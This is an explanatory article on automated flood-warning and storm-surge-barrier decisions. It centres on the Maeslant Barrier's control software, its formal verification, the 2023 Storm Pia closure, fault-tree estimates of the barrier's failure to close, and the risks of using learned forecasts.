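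Bernknopf and colleagues calculated in hindsight that adding satellite-based estimates of soil moisture to the official forecast before the 2011 flood in Valley City, North Dakota, could have brought decisions forward by five days and cut the cost of protection by $1.7 million. The satellite data improved the forecast that year, but the results were mixed in four other flood years, so the figure is an example of what better timing can save and not an average.

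Hydrologists often express a forecast's economic value as a share of the savings that a perfect forecast would bring. Errorcastnet's creators report that it increased economic value by more than 380% over the National Water Model, especially for floods above the 20-year level. The extra savings depend on the original share. If the original forecasts captured 10% of the possible savings, a 380% increase would bring the share to 48%.

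### When the probability is wrong

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often floods occur, so that floods follow about one in ten of its 10% forecasts. Suppose that a model gives the town with the 5% threshold a 3% chance of flooding, but floods follow such forecasts 10% of the time. The town leaves its barriers in storage, and over 100 such forecasts it loses about $10 million to floods, when putting the barriers up every time would have cost $5 million. The opposite error costs less in this example. If the model gives 10% and the true figure is 3%, the town spends $5 million over 100 forecasts to avoid about $3 million of damage.

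An error matters only when it moves the probability across the user's threshold. A forecast of 60% that should have been 30% would make no difference to the town, but it would lead the factory to close when it should have stayed open.

An agency can correct a miscalibrated model by comparing the model's past probabilities with what happened, if there are enough cases. In 100 forecasts, a true chance of 3% would produce about three floods and a true chance of 10% about ten, which is usually enough to tell them apart. For 100-year floods, agencies have to pool many rivers to get enough cases, and the average can hide large errors in the probabilities for a particular town. The published evaluation of Google's version 2 didn't check its probabilities, so it gives a user no basis for trusting a 5% threshold.

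### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Following the cost–loss rule can lead to many false alarms. If the town acts whenever a calibrated forecast gives a 5% chance of flooding, no flood will follow 19 times out of 20, on average. This is sensible if each decision has no effect on later ones, but residents may stop responding after several false alarms.

The evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed. In a laboratory experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. A high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Showing the probability of freezing improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice. The size of the effect may be different for floods, because deciding whether to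 salt imaginary roads is very different from deciding whether to leave home at night.

An agency that suspects such an effect can include it in the rule. Let D be the future harm from one false alarm, through people ignoring later warnings. Acting now costs C plus (1 − p) × D, so the threshold becomes

p > (C + D) / (L + D).

The town's threshold rises from 5% to 6.9% if D is $20,000 and to 21% if D is $200,000. Nobody has measured D for floods well enough to choose between such figures, so it is hard to justify withholding a warning just to protect public trust.

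Confusing or undelivered warnings are a better-documented problem. Tran, Huan and colleagues cite a review of six of this century's worst weather disasters in which the forecasts were at least fair, but communication and response failed. In 2013, forecasters accurately predicted Typhoon Haiyan's landfall in the Philippines two days ahead, but many residents did not understand the term "storm surge", and more than 7,000 people died.

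### Who sends the warning

It is unclear whether any public authority issues flood warnings from a machine-learning model without a person's approval. In the better-documented cases, such as the US River Forecast Centers and Dublin's pilot, a person reviews the model's output before it reaches the public.

Google is closer to publishing forecasts automatically. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (Nevo, Morin and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of the system behind Flood Hub, Google's flood forecasting site. Staff could hardly check every forecast on the site by hand. Google is not the official warning authority in the countries it covers, but people may act on its forecasts before any official warning arrives.

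The case for human approval depends partly on how long it takes. Dublin's model gave more than half a day's notice in trials, so half an hour of checking would use little of that time. For a flash flood with two hours' notice, the same half hour would use a quarter of the time available to move people. An authority could send the most urgent alerts automatically and have staff review the rest, but it would first need to know how often the automatic alerts were wrong. Human approval is also much less useful if staff trust the model so much that they stop checking.

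## How an automatic storm surge barrier decides to close

At the Maeslant Barrier, software triggers a closure once the forecast water level exceeds 3.00 metres above NAP at Rotterdam or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht. Two hollow steel gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, then float out of docks on opposite banks of the shipping channel and sink to the bottom.

### From the forecast to the closing command

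*A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes three main parts of the barrier's software. BOS, a Dutch abbreviation for "Decision and Support System", decides when to close and open the barrier. BesW runs the docks, doors, pumps and valves. BesL drives the locomobile, the machine on each bank that pushes a gate into the river and pulls it back. Each gate has its own BesW and BesL. BOS sends its commands to the northern BesW, which passes them to the southern one.

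BOS collects readings from weather and water-level stations, checks the state of the barrier and runs a flood simulation to predict the water level. A module called the BOS script holds the rules for what to do next. These rules depend partly on how long remains before the forecast level passes the limit, according to Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods to the design*. As that moment approaches, BOS moves from rest to a warning stage, then blocks the channel to ships, and then closes the barrier. If a new forecast no longer shows extreme water levels, BOS can return to rest.

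The gates normally stand in dry docks, so they need water under them before they can move. The closing sequence is as follows:

1. BesW lets river water into each dock until the level inside matches the river and the gate floats.
2. BesW opens the dock door. It treats this step as finished only when at least two limit switches, which are sensors at the end of the door's travel, show that the door is open.
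3. BesL pushes the gate out into the channel.
4. BesW fills the gate's compartments with water so that it sinks, level and at a controlled speed, onto a concrete sill.

Sinking the gates is the most delicate step. Each gate has 13 compartments and about 35 pumps, according to Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*. BesW measures the gate's tilt, the gap beneath it and the water in each compartment, then looks up the pump and valve settings in control tables. The design allows for the failure of some pumps.

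Opening reverses the sequence. BesW pumps the gates out until they float, BesL pulls them back, and BesW closes the dock doors and lowers the water in the docks. The Rhine keeps flowing while the barrier is shut, so if the gates stayed down too long, river water could flood the land they protect from the sea.

The operational team on site watches the closure and steps in if BOS fails or seems about to make a wrong decision. The computer screens mainly provide information, and the team uses a separate panel of buttons to take control, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *BESW 2030* (2025).

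### Why software makes the decision

Goorden and colleagues report that an analysis during the design found that the barrier would be less reliable if people made the decisions in critical situations. Because few closures were expected, an operator would decide whether to close it only a few times in a career, perhaps at night, and might hesitate, knowing that a needless closure stops ships reaching Rotterdam. Software applies the same rule every time, without that delay.

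But a fixed rule doesn't cover anything its designers left out, so they still needed a team that could overrule it. This brings back some of the risk they wanted to remove, because the team could also stop a closure that BOS had correctly ordered.

BOS applies rules that engineers wrote and doesn't learn from past storms, although CGI (2017), the company that built and maintains it, calls it an "intelligent" system.

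### Proving that the software is correct

A barrier that rarely closes gives engineers few chances to find software faults in real storms. Tests help, but only cover the situations someone thought to try. The developers of BOS therefore also used formal methods, which describe software in mathematical notation so that people or programs can prove how it will behave.

The developers used two notations in the 1990s, Z and Promela. Z describes what each function does. For the function that sends a command to the barrier, for example, it specifies which inputs are allowed, what must be true beforehand and what the function then sends. Promela describes the order in which parts of a program act and exchange messages. A tool called Spin searches a Promela model for faults such as deadlock, in which two parts wait for each other forever. The developers used Spin on three critical subsystems, including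 the one that controls the barrier's machinery.

This work had two gaps. Programmers wrote the final C++ code by hand, so it could differ from the specification. The developers also never wrote the BOS script in formal notation, so the rules for when to close the barrier existed only as ordinary text.

Beers and colleagues describe a later study of the component "Determine Excessive Water Level", in which researchers translated the code into a form that a theorem prover could analyse and found some discrepancies between the code and the Z specification. These discrepancies aren't necessarily dangerous, since the code may be right and the specification wrong, but they matter because this component bears directly on the decision to close.

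Goorden and colleagues worked on the second gap by translating part of the BOS script into 19 models of components and 95 requirements. A program then took a few seconds to calculate a controller that meets all the requirements. Finding the requirements was much harder, because the documents listed steps in order without explaining why the order mattered.

Before raising the water in the docks, for example, BOS sends a message to the harbour control centre. The researchers first assumed that BOS had to wait for the centre's confirmation. The barrier's experts explained that if no confirmation arrives in time, BOS issues a warning and carries on. A new controller built on the researchers' assumption could have left the gates in dry docks if the connection to the port had failed.

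### Forty checks on BesW

Beers and colleagues applied formal methods to BesW, partly to prepare for its replacement. Nobody had formally checked the official design document, which contains about 15,000 lines of low-level control code. The team rewrote it as a model of about 5,000 lines in a language called mCRL2.

The model has about 500 trillion possible states. Checking them one at a time, at a million per second, would take nearly 16 years. The researchers' tools first simplified the model and then checked each property in no more than 40 minutes, on a server with 1.5 terabytes of memory.

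They checked 40 properties taken from the design document and from conversations with experts on the barrier. On the first check, 36 were valid, including the rule that the door-opening step ends only when at least two limit switches show an open door.

Three became valid after changes. In one case, the experts had deliberately left out a condition to test whether the method would detect the error, which it did. The faulty version covered when to fasten the catch on the dock door but omitted the requirement that the door be closed.

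The last property, which required the dock pumps to stay off whenever BesL reported that a gate was out of position, was itself incorrect. The researchers learned that this function came from an older specification and was no longer in use, so the failed check did not reveal a danger at the barrier.

Building the model exposed a more serious problem. When pumps malfunction, the design can switch on more pumps than the power budget allows. The overload might then cut power to pumps that still work. This fault appears only after other equipment has failed, so ordinary tests could easily miss it.

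A similar study of BesL found that four properties were false because of errors in its functional description. The researchers could not check some other properties because the model had too many states.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof about a model applies to the barrier only as far as the model matches it. Beers and colleagues included only a limited set of water levels in their model and left out some combinations of failed pumps and valves. They also replaced the complex calculations behind sensor readings with single values, simplified the timing of device controls and omitted the protocol BOS and BesW use to communicate.

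The researchers also assumed that commands arrive in a sensible order. Under the real design document, BesW could accept an order to move a gate out while the dock door is still shut. They ruled out such sequences in the model to limit the number of possible states. The proofs therefore don't show that BesW would be safe if BOS had a fault or if an intruder sent commands in its place.

The proofs also don't cover the code that runs at the barrier today, because the researchers modelled the design document. The earlier comparison of code and specification for BOS shows why that distinction matters. The 40 properties are public, but outsiders can't repeat the checks because Rijkswaterstaat keeps the full BesW model confidential for national security.

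A software proof can't rule out some causes of failure, such as a wrong wind forecast. It also can't show that 3.00 metres is the right limit, that a valve will turn or that the engineers thought of every property worth checking.

### The closure of 21 December 2023

Storm Pia triggered the first automatic closure at the barrier's normal closing level, 26 years after the barrier entered service. The official account, *Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), also covers the Hartel Barrier, a smaller barrier on a nearby canal that BOS closed at the same time.

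| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December, 01:00 | BOS pages the operational team |
| 03:00 | The team is complete, with closure expected at 20:10 |
| 12:10 | The port receives an advance warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives the request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | The signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates move out |
| 20:40 | The gates begin to sink |
| 21:30 | Both gates are on the bottom |
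| 22 December, 02:00 | The river stands higher than the sea |
| 04:00 | The gates are afloat again |
| 04:30 | The gates are back in their docks |
| 05:00 | Shipping resumes |

BOS controlled the whole closure and the team had no reason to intervene. The gates moved out at exactly the time expected 17 hours earlier. Five hours passed between the request to stop shipping and the gates reaching the bottom, so the barrier has to act on a forecast. If it waited until the measured level reached 3.00 metres, it would close far too late.

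The decision was close. At 10:00 the national water management centre forecast a peak of 3.00 metres at Rotterdam with the barrier open, exactly the limit. The forecast for Dordrecht was 2.40 metres, half a metre below its limit. Zijderveld and colleagues attribute the closure to an expected exceedance at Rotterdam, but they don't give the level BOS calculated.

The water at Rotterdam peaked at 2.44 metres, 56 centimetres below the forecast, but by then the gates were holding back the sea, so the difference doesn't measure the forecast's error. After a successful closure, the water level behind the barrier can't show whether the closure was needed. The best check is at Hoek van Holland, on the seaward side, where the forecast was 3.10 metres and the water reached 3.13. That suggests the Rotterdam forecast was about right too.

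Forecasts for other parts of the coast were less accurate. At Delfzijl, in the north, the forecast peak was 58 centimetres too high. The centre's standard allows an error of up to 65 centimetres. A much smaller error could have kept the Maeslant Barrier open in December 2023, or closed it in a storm that stayed below the closing limit.

The storm was also hard to predict several days ahead. The water level that Hoek van Holland eventually reached was near the top of the range forecast on 17 December. The surge added 1.98 metres to the tide there, which happens about five times a century. It arrived close to a neap tide, when high water is lower than usual, and the sea would have risen further at spring tide.

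### The closures of 2007 and 2018

The barrier had closed during storms before December 2023. Rijkswaterstaat dates the first closure to 2007, and Goorden and colleagues mention another for a storm in January 2018. But Bakker and colleagues write that every closure before December 2023 was either a test or happened because the operator intervened.

For 2018, the two accounts are consistent if a storm was the reason for the closure but staff initiated it. The 2007 closure is less clear, because BOS appears to have carried it out autonomously. Staff had probably lowered the closing level in advance and then left BOS to act. This would fit the storm report's description of 2023 as the first automatic closure at the *normal* level. An appendix to that report lists the closing criterion as 2.60 metres at Rotterdam, although the main text gives 3.00, which suggests that the agency has used a lower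 setting at some point.

The earlier closures showed that the gates could close in a storm, but only the 2023 closure tested the full sequence at the normal limit, from BOS's own forecast to the gates reaching the riverbed. A single success provides little evidence about how often that sequence would fail.

### How other barriers decide

| Barrier | Who orders a closure | Basis for the decision |
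|---|---|---|
| Maeslant | BOS, with a team that can intervene | Forecast level at Rotterdam or Dordrecht |
| Ramspol | An automatic system | Measured water level and direction of flow |
| Eastern Scheldt | An operating team, with an automatic emergency system | Forecast level just outside the barrier |
| Thames | A Duty Controller | Forecast tide and surge, combined with river flow |
| MOSE, Venice | Officials | Forecast tide level in the city |

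Ramspol, an inflatable dam in the Netherlands, avoids forecast errors by closing based on measured water levels. This works because the dam can inflate quickly and has no gates to float out of docks. However, a faulty water-level sensor can directly affect the decision to close.

At the Eastern Scheldt Barrier, people act first and the automatic system is the backup, the reverse of the Maeslant Barrier. During Storm Pia, an automatic message at 10:11 warned of a peak of 3.20 metres, above the closing level of 3.00 metres, and a team then gathered to prepare the closure. The team also had to judge whether the barrier could reopen at the next low tide, because the sea was expected to fall only slightly below the water level inside.

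Software could also apply the Thames Barrier's matrix of tide, surge and river flow, so complexity alone doesn't explain why a person decides whether to close that barrier but not the one at Rotterdam.

MOSE is a system of hinged gates at the three inlets to the Venetian lagoon. On 8 December 2020, about two months after its first use against a real flood, the forecast stayed below the 1.30 metres then required for a closure, so officials left the gates down. The tide reached about 1.38 metres and flooded the city. This happened because the forecast was too low and the procedure left too little time to correct the decision when the weather changed, not because the gates failed. An automatic system with the same forecast and the same limit would also have left the gates down.

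### Do any barriers use learned forecasts?

There is no well-documented case of a storm surge barrier closing because of a neural network's forecast. BOS relies on a flood simulation. The Dutch water management centre's forecasts for Storm Pia also came from hydrodynamic models, which calculate how wind and air pressure move the sea. Those models used weather forecasts from conventional physics-based models.

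Venice's tide forecasting centre has long used both hydrodynamic models and statistical models fitted to past tides and air pressure. The statistical models are machine learning only in the broad sense that they learn from data, and they are far simpler than an LSTM. Forecasters weigh the results before officials decide whether to close the barrier.

Machine learning could influence the decision without any change to a barrier's own software. The Dutch centre uses ECMWF weather forecasts for its long-range outlook, and ECMWF now runs a machine-learning weather model alongside its conventional one. If an agency used the machine-learning wind forecast to drive its surge model, BOS could apply the same rule to a prediction based partly on machine learning. The formal proofs would still hold, but they would not cover this new source of error. The agency would need to test the machine-learning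 forecast separately on severe North Sea storms, particularly to check whether it underestimates the strongest winds.

### Replacing the control systems

According to Goorden and colleagues, BOS still works as intended, but few people in industry now understand the notations its developers used. Rijkswaterstaat intends to redesign it, though plans to replace the systems that carry out BOS's commands are further along. Computable's *Logica beheert ict Europoortkering tot 2028* (2011) reports that the existing maintenance contract runs until 2028.

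Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, a Dutch government review council, examined one of these projects in *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023). The €32.1 million project would replace the hardware and software of BesL and of BesH, the Hartel Barrier's control system, so the council's warnings are not about BOS. The council considered the approach unnecessarily risky because Rijkswaterstaat had not examined replacing only the hardware and keeping the proven software.

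The council's main evidence was that none of about 2,100 incidents at the two barriers over 12 years could be traced to faults in the existing software. This is a good argument against replacing the software without a clear reason, but it is weaker evidence about rare emergencies, because most of the experience came from monthly tests and one full closure a year. A fault that appears only when several pumps fail in a storm could stay hidden for decades. The council also had access to only some of the log files.

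The council was also concerned that nobody had a complete description of what the old software did. An attempt to reconstruct its functions had left 15 questions open for BesH and 77 for BesL. The new test environment wasn't based on that reconstruction, so the software, its description and the tests could all differ from one another. A supplier might build a system that passed the tests but behaved differently from the old one. The council advised Rijkswaterstaat to keep the software unless it proved insufficiently reliable, and to remove these discrepancies in either case. Rijkswaterstaat had by then paused the tender.

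Replacing BesW is a separate project, and keeping the old system is harder to defend in this case. In *BESW 2030*, Rijkswaterstaat states that BesW will reach the end of its technical life in 2030, can't be replaced like for like, and doesn't meet current legal requirements for machine safety and cybersecurity. Several attempts to replace it, under different kinds of contract, have failed.

The agency now wants up to three suppliers to build part of the system as a trial before it chooses one. Rijkswaterstaat's *Verslag 2e Marktconsultatie project BESW* (2025) links this approach to the council's advice on the earlier project and acknowledges that some of the design documents are incomplete or contradictory. The agency moved the start of the tender from February to September 2026, partly to account for a new review by the council, and still expected delivery in 2030. It is unclear whether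 the tender began on time.

Potential suppliers broadly supported the trial, but some thought nine months would be more realistic than six, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Terugkoppeling Schriftelijke Marktconsultatie II project BESW* (2026). Some also advised against model-based working, but Beers and colleagues argue that their mCRL2 model could serve as the specification for any future BesW. They accept that few barrier experts and programmers know how to use such models, and see training as the biggest obstacle. If the new supplier can't read the model, Rijkswaterstaat could again have a precise specification that few people can use, as it did with BOS.

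## The probability that a barrier fails to close

Dutch law allows the Maeslant Barrier to fail in no more than 1 of every 100 closures. Storms require a closure so rarely that nobody can check compliance by counting failures. Engineers instead calculate the probability of failure by estimating how often each part fails and working out which combinations of failures would leave the barrier open.

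### A small fault tree

Engineers usually estimate this probability with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and branches down through logic gates to the faults that could cause it. The event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. If the events below are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is close to the sum when the probabilities are small.

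Suppose a barrier can fail to close in four ways:

| Branch | What has to go wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The forecast is too low to trigger a closure | 0.001 |
| Software | The control software fails | 0.002 |
| Power | The grid fails (0.02) AND the backup generator fails (0.05) | 0.001 |
| Pumps | One pump fails (0.03) AND its duplicate fails (0.03) | 0.0009 |

Any one of these would keep the barrier open, so an OR gate joins them. The probability that the barrier fails to close is therefore 1 − 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.999 × 0.9991, or about 0.0049, which is roughly 1 failure in 200 closures. With only one pump, the probability would be about 1 in 30.

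A second component can make a barrier more or less reliable, depending on how the components are arranged. The Hollandsche IJssel barrier, the oldest storm surge barrier, has two gates one behind the other, and either can shut out the sea. Water gets in only if both fail, so a fault tree combines their failures with an AND gate. Mooyaart reports that the barrier's planners considered this arrangement as reliable as a dam, although the second gate was not installed until 1976, 18 years after the barrier was completed. At the Maeslant Barrier, each gate closes half the channel. If either fails to close, it leaves a large opening, so the fault tree uses an OR gate and the second gate adds to the risk.

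### When duplicate pumps fail together

Multiplying 0.03 by 0.03 assumes that the two pumps fail for unrelated reasons. But identical pumps may fail together because they draw in the same silt, come from the same faulty batch or were affected by the same maintenance mistake, which is called common-cause failure. A simple way to include it in the calculation is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicates.

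If the beta factor is 10%, each pump's failure probability of 0.03 splits into 0.003 for shared causes and 0.027 for separate ones. The pump branch's failure probability becomes 0.003 + 0.027², or about 0.0037, four times the earlier figure. The barrier's total rises to 0.0077, about 1 failure in 130 closures.

Adding a third identical pump would barely help. If the failures were independent, it would cut the pump branch's failure probability to 0.00003, but the shared causes keep it at 0.003. A pump of a different design, with its own water intake and power supply, would help more.

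The same problem affects the Maeslant Barrier's ballast system, which sinks the gates and contains many identical components. Five experts reviewed an old analysis of the barrier for Mooyaart, and more realistic estimates of common-cause failure were among the five most promising improvements to emerge. Mooyaart recommends starting with the test records of the ballast components.

### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10

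The design requirement for the Maeslant Barrier allowed at most one failure in 1,000 closures. Soon after the barrier opened, experts at Rijkswaterstaat doubted that it met this requirement, and in 2000 the agency decided to redo the analysis. In 2003 the consultancy NRG estimated the failure probability at about 1 in 10.

Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the gap. One is that the designers used a single failure probability for all the software, whereas NRG estimated one for each software task. If a closure needs 20 tasks and each fails once in 1,000 times, the software as a whole fails in about 2% of closures. Even NRG's lowest probability for a single task was higher than the designers' figure for all the software.

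The designers had also assumed a high-standard safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up. Its absence affected many branches at once, because poor maintenance, slow repairs and weak training can make many faults more likely.

The estimated probability of failure to close rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 largely because the assumptions changed, and neither figure was a measured failure rate. NRG's estimate may have been too pessimistic about software. Waasdorp (2025), in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, found that the barrier's fault tree still uses a 2003 method for estimating software reliability, which later researchers criticised as unreliable.

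Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not reach 1 failure in 1,000 and examined the cost of a weaker requirement. A 2006 study found that allowing 1 failure in 100 would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dike, so the agency adopted 1 in 100 as its requirement. Mooyaart calculates, however, that a sea-level rise of about 25 centimetres could make the economically best requirement ten times stricter, or about 1 in 1,000 again.

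### Bringing people back to make repairs

The designers had automated the closure to avoid human error, but Rijkswaterstaat gave people a formal role again to meet the new requirement, this time to repair faults during a closure. It also introduced a maintenance programme that prioritises the parts that contribute most to the risk.

In a fault tree, human recovery adds an AND gate, because the barrier stays open only if a fault occurs and staff fail to correct it in time. If software fails in 2 of every 1,000 closures and staff correct nine out of ten of these failures in time, the probability that a software fault leaves the barrier open falls from 0.002 to 0.0002 per closure.

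The Maeslant estimate depends heavily on staff rescuing closures that would otherwise fail. Without these rescues, the 2005 fault tree gives a failure probability of 4%, and the more recent one that Waasdorp examined gives 7%. To bring 7% down to 1%, staff would have to rescue six out of every seven such closures.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the original reason for automation. Staff rarely have to decide under pressure whether to shut a major port, whereas they can practise restarting a pump every month. But the repairs aren't independent. One small team might face several faults in the same night, and a storm that cuts the power could also delay the people sent to restore it.

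Waasdorp tested how much training might matter, using human error rates from a handbook for the American nuclear industry. With the estimated probability of failure set at 1% for ordinary training, it fell to 0.4% with good training and rose to 9% with poor training. The 9% is probably too high, because the estimate is only 7% with no human recovery, unless poorly trained staff would do more harm than good. The wide range still matters because nobody has checked the assumed success rates against how the barrier's staff perform.

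### What the analysis leaves out

Official assessments have often put the failure probability above 1 in 100, even with human recovery. Rijkswaterstaat has since added a backup way to control the ballast system. According to Mooyaart, the agency's reliability experts say that the analysis omits important kinds of failure and is too poor to validate. The fault tree covers more than 1,200 pages, and Mooyaart could not reproduce its current results after years of poorly documented changes.

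Waasdorp listed 58 possible omissions and weaknesses and concentrated on three areas: events missing from the model, ageing components and untested repairs by people. Waasdorp concludes that these could raise the estimated probability of failure about tenfold or cut it by up to half.

Ageing matters because the fault tree mostly uses constant failure rates for components. Experts update the rates each year for parts they know are wearing out, but they rely largely on judgement instead of records of how long such parts last.

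The tree also gives some components a failure probability of exactly zero, which is implausible. The software that controls the dock doors contributes most to the total failure probability, and moving it up one reliability class cut that total by a fifth. A single circuit board, about 20 levels down the tree, then became the weak point.

Four experts also estimated how much the missing events might add. One of their main concerns was that the analysis assumes equipment is as reliable in a severe storm as on a calm day. One expert thought storm conditions could as much as double the failure probability. If a severe storm raised the chance of a grid failure in the small tree above from 2% to 20%, the power branch would rise from 0.001 to 0.01, which would be more than the other three branches combined.

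Adding the experts' middle estimates for the missing events to the official 1% would more than double it. This probably overstates the increase, because several of the events overlap. Waasdorp also calculates a combined failure probability of 31% to 39%, but describes it as illustrative. That range is far too high to use, because the formula counts the official 1% again for every event.

### How often a failed closure would flood Rotterdam

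A failed closure doesn't always cause a flood. The barrier closes when the forecast water level is about 3 metres, but Mooyaart estimates that Rotterdam's inner defences would fail at 3.6 metres. Without the barrier, the water would exceed that level about once in 100 years. If the barrier fails in 1 of 100 closures, failed closures would cause a flood about once in 10,000 years.

Mooyaart simulated 100 million storms to compare failure to close with other causes of flooding. The table gives the expected number of floods per million years, rounded.

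| Cause | Barrier fails 1 time in 100 | Barrier fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment or control failure during closure | 100 | 10 |
| High water despite a successful closure | 20 | 20 |
| Forecast too low to trigger a closure | 10 | 10 |
| Structural collapse | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 140 | 42 |

Failure to close accounts for more than 70% of the total, so it is the obvious target for improvement. Making closure ten times more reliable would cut floods by a factor of only about three, and river water building up behind the closed gates would then be the largest cause.

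### Why experience can't prove the figure

If a barrier fails with probability p, the chance that it completes n independent closures without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with such a record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3 / n.

To show with 95% confidence that a barrier fails in at most 1 in 100 closures, its operators would need about 300 closures in a row without a failure. If storms require one closure every ten years, that would take 3,000 years. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 would take 30,000 years, and a single failure in that time would raise the number of closures needed by more than half.

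The Maeslant Barrier has had only one automatic storm closure at its normal level, which is too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on its probability of failing to close. Even if none of the Thames Barrier's 221 flood closures failed, its upper bound would be about 1.4%, still above 1 in 100. The Thames record is also weak evidence of the Maeslant Barrier's reliability, because the two barriers have different gates and control systems.

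### What test closures add

If the Maeslant Barrier completed 30 yearly test closures without a failure, that would be good evidence against NRG's figure of a 1 in 10 chance of failure per closure, because a barrier that unreliable would have a 96% chance of failing at least once. The tests couldn't establish whether the true figure was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, since a barrier with either failure rate would probably pass all 30.

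Tests are more useful for finding hidden faults. An idle pump can break without anyone noticing until the next test. If such faults occur at a rate λ and the interval between tests is T, the pump is broken on average for a fraction λT/2 of the time. With one fault every 50 years, the pump is broken 1% of the time if it is tested annually and less than 0.1% if it is tested monthly. One of the five improvements that Mooyaart's experts ranked highest was to test one of the barrier's systems every month instead of every four months.

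Tests also provide data on individual parts. If a monthly test started all of the roughly 70 ballast pumps, it would produce about 840 starts a year, enough to estimate how often a single pump fails. Common-cause failures, in which many pumps fail together, are harder to measure because each test provides only one chance to observe them. At one test a month, 300 tests would take 25 years.

A calm-weather test can't reproduce high waves or a storm-related power cut, and it usually starts with a planned order instead of a forecast of dangerous conditions. Maintenance can also introduce new faults. Waasdorp describes a water pump that staff serviced but didn't test afterwards, so they discovered the fault only when they needed the pump. A short test after each repair would catch many such mistakes.

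### A learned forecast in the fault tree

The Venice flood of December 2020 seems to count as an operational failure under the definition in Mooyaart's thesis, which includes a forecast error that prevents a closure. Mooyaart nevertheless writes that no barrier failures have been reported.

A learned forecast would belong in the forecast branch of the tree. This branch has no single probability, because an error of 30 centimetres matters much less in a huge storm than in one just above the limit. Mooyaart's simulation assumes that forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and that the barrier closes at a forecast of about 3.1 metres. For a storm that peaks at h metres,

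probability of no closure order = 1 − Φ((h − 3.1) / 0.2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 3.6 metres, the probability is 0.6%. Averaged over all storms above that level, it is about 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% for equipment and control failures.

If a learned model had the same spread of errors but predicted severe storms 20 centimetres too low on average, the average probability of a missed closure would rise to about 1.4%. Forecast errors would then cause roughly 145 floods per million years instead of 10, and Rotterdam's total would about double. Such a bias is realistic, because LSTMs often underpredict the largest river floods.

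A good average score over ordinary days would therefore be poor evidence for this branch. The agency would need to measure the model's errors in severe storms that were not in its training data, running it on the weather forecasts available when the closing decision was due. Counting misses wouldn't be practical, because the agency would need about 3,000 severe storms without a miss to show that the probability of one is below 0.1%.

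Measuring the bias is much easier. If errors have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, 30 severe storms are enough to estimate the average error to within about 7 centimetres. That would reveal a 20-centimetre bias, but it wouldn't show whether very large errors are as rare as the bell curve implies. If the same bell curve held at Delfzijl, an error of at least 58 centimetres in either direction should occur only about once in 270 forecasts. The error there during Storm Pia was 58 centimetres. This is a reason to test Mooyaart's assumption for Rotterdam, though it doesn't disprove it, because Delfzijl is a different site.

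A single site has too few severe storms for such tests. Researchers could add storms from other coasts or run the model on archived forecasts of past storms, provided the model's errors in those cases resemble its errors at the barrier. They would have to repeat the tests after retraining the model, because the new version could make different errors.

The tree would also need a separate entry for the model crashing or losing its input data, because operators can see these failures and switch to another forecast. They would have no such warning if the model produced a plausible forecast that was half a metre too low.

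### Forecasts that are wrong together

Using several forecasts reduces the risk of missing a necessary closure, but by less if their errors share a cause. Suppose two models each miss 1% of the storms that require a closure, and the barrier closes if either predicts a level above the limit. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1 storm in 10,000. If half of each model's misses had a shared cause, both would miss about 1 in 200, so the second model would only halve the risk. It would also cause more unnecessary closures.

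The closing rule also affects the risk of a missed closure. If it required both models to predict a level above the limit, either one could prevent a necessary closure, so adding the second model would increase that risk. Averaging the two forecasts avoids this but doesn't remove shared errors. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 14 centimetres when the errors are independent, but 19 centimetres when their correlation is 0.8.

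Shared errors are likely because surge forecasts often depend on the same wind forecast. If the predicted wind is too weak, a neural network and a physics-based surge model will both predict too little water. Two neural networks may also share training records that contain too few extreme storms. Before treating a second forecast as a backup, an agency should check how often both forecasts were too low in the same storm.

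Staff are less able to correct errors here than in other parts of the tree. They can see that a pump has stopped, but they usually judge the coming storm from the same forecasts the software uses. By the time the measured water level shows that those forecasts were wrong, it may be too late to close the barrier.

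## Automated control of pumps, drains and reservoirs

A city's pumps and valves operate every time it rains heavily, whereas a storm surge barrier may go unused for years. Drains and reservoirs therefore provide more evidence of how a controller behaves, and researchers have tried learned controllers on them more often. Controlling them is also more complicated than deciding whether to close a gate, because the controller must set how much water to release and when.

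### The storage equation and three ways to use it

The water in a basin changes from one hour to the next according to

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Iₜ − Rₜ − Oₜ

where S is the stored volume, I the inflow, R the release through the valve and O the overflow. The constraints are that storage must stay between zero and the basin's capacity, and the release between zero and what the valve can pass. Water that doesn't fit becomes overflow.

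The objective puts a price on each unwanted outcome, for example:

cost = sum over all hours of (a × overflow + b × release above the safe flow downstream + c × change in valve position)

The weights a, b and c express priorities. If b is zero, the controller can flood the people below the basin without worsening its score.

With a fixed rule, engineers decide the response in advance, such as opening the valve when the basin holds 7,000 cubic metres. Model predictive control instead uses the storage equation and a rainfall forecast to simulate many sequences of releases. It selects the sequence that scores best, carries out its first step, and repeats the calculation with new measurements.

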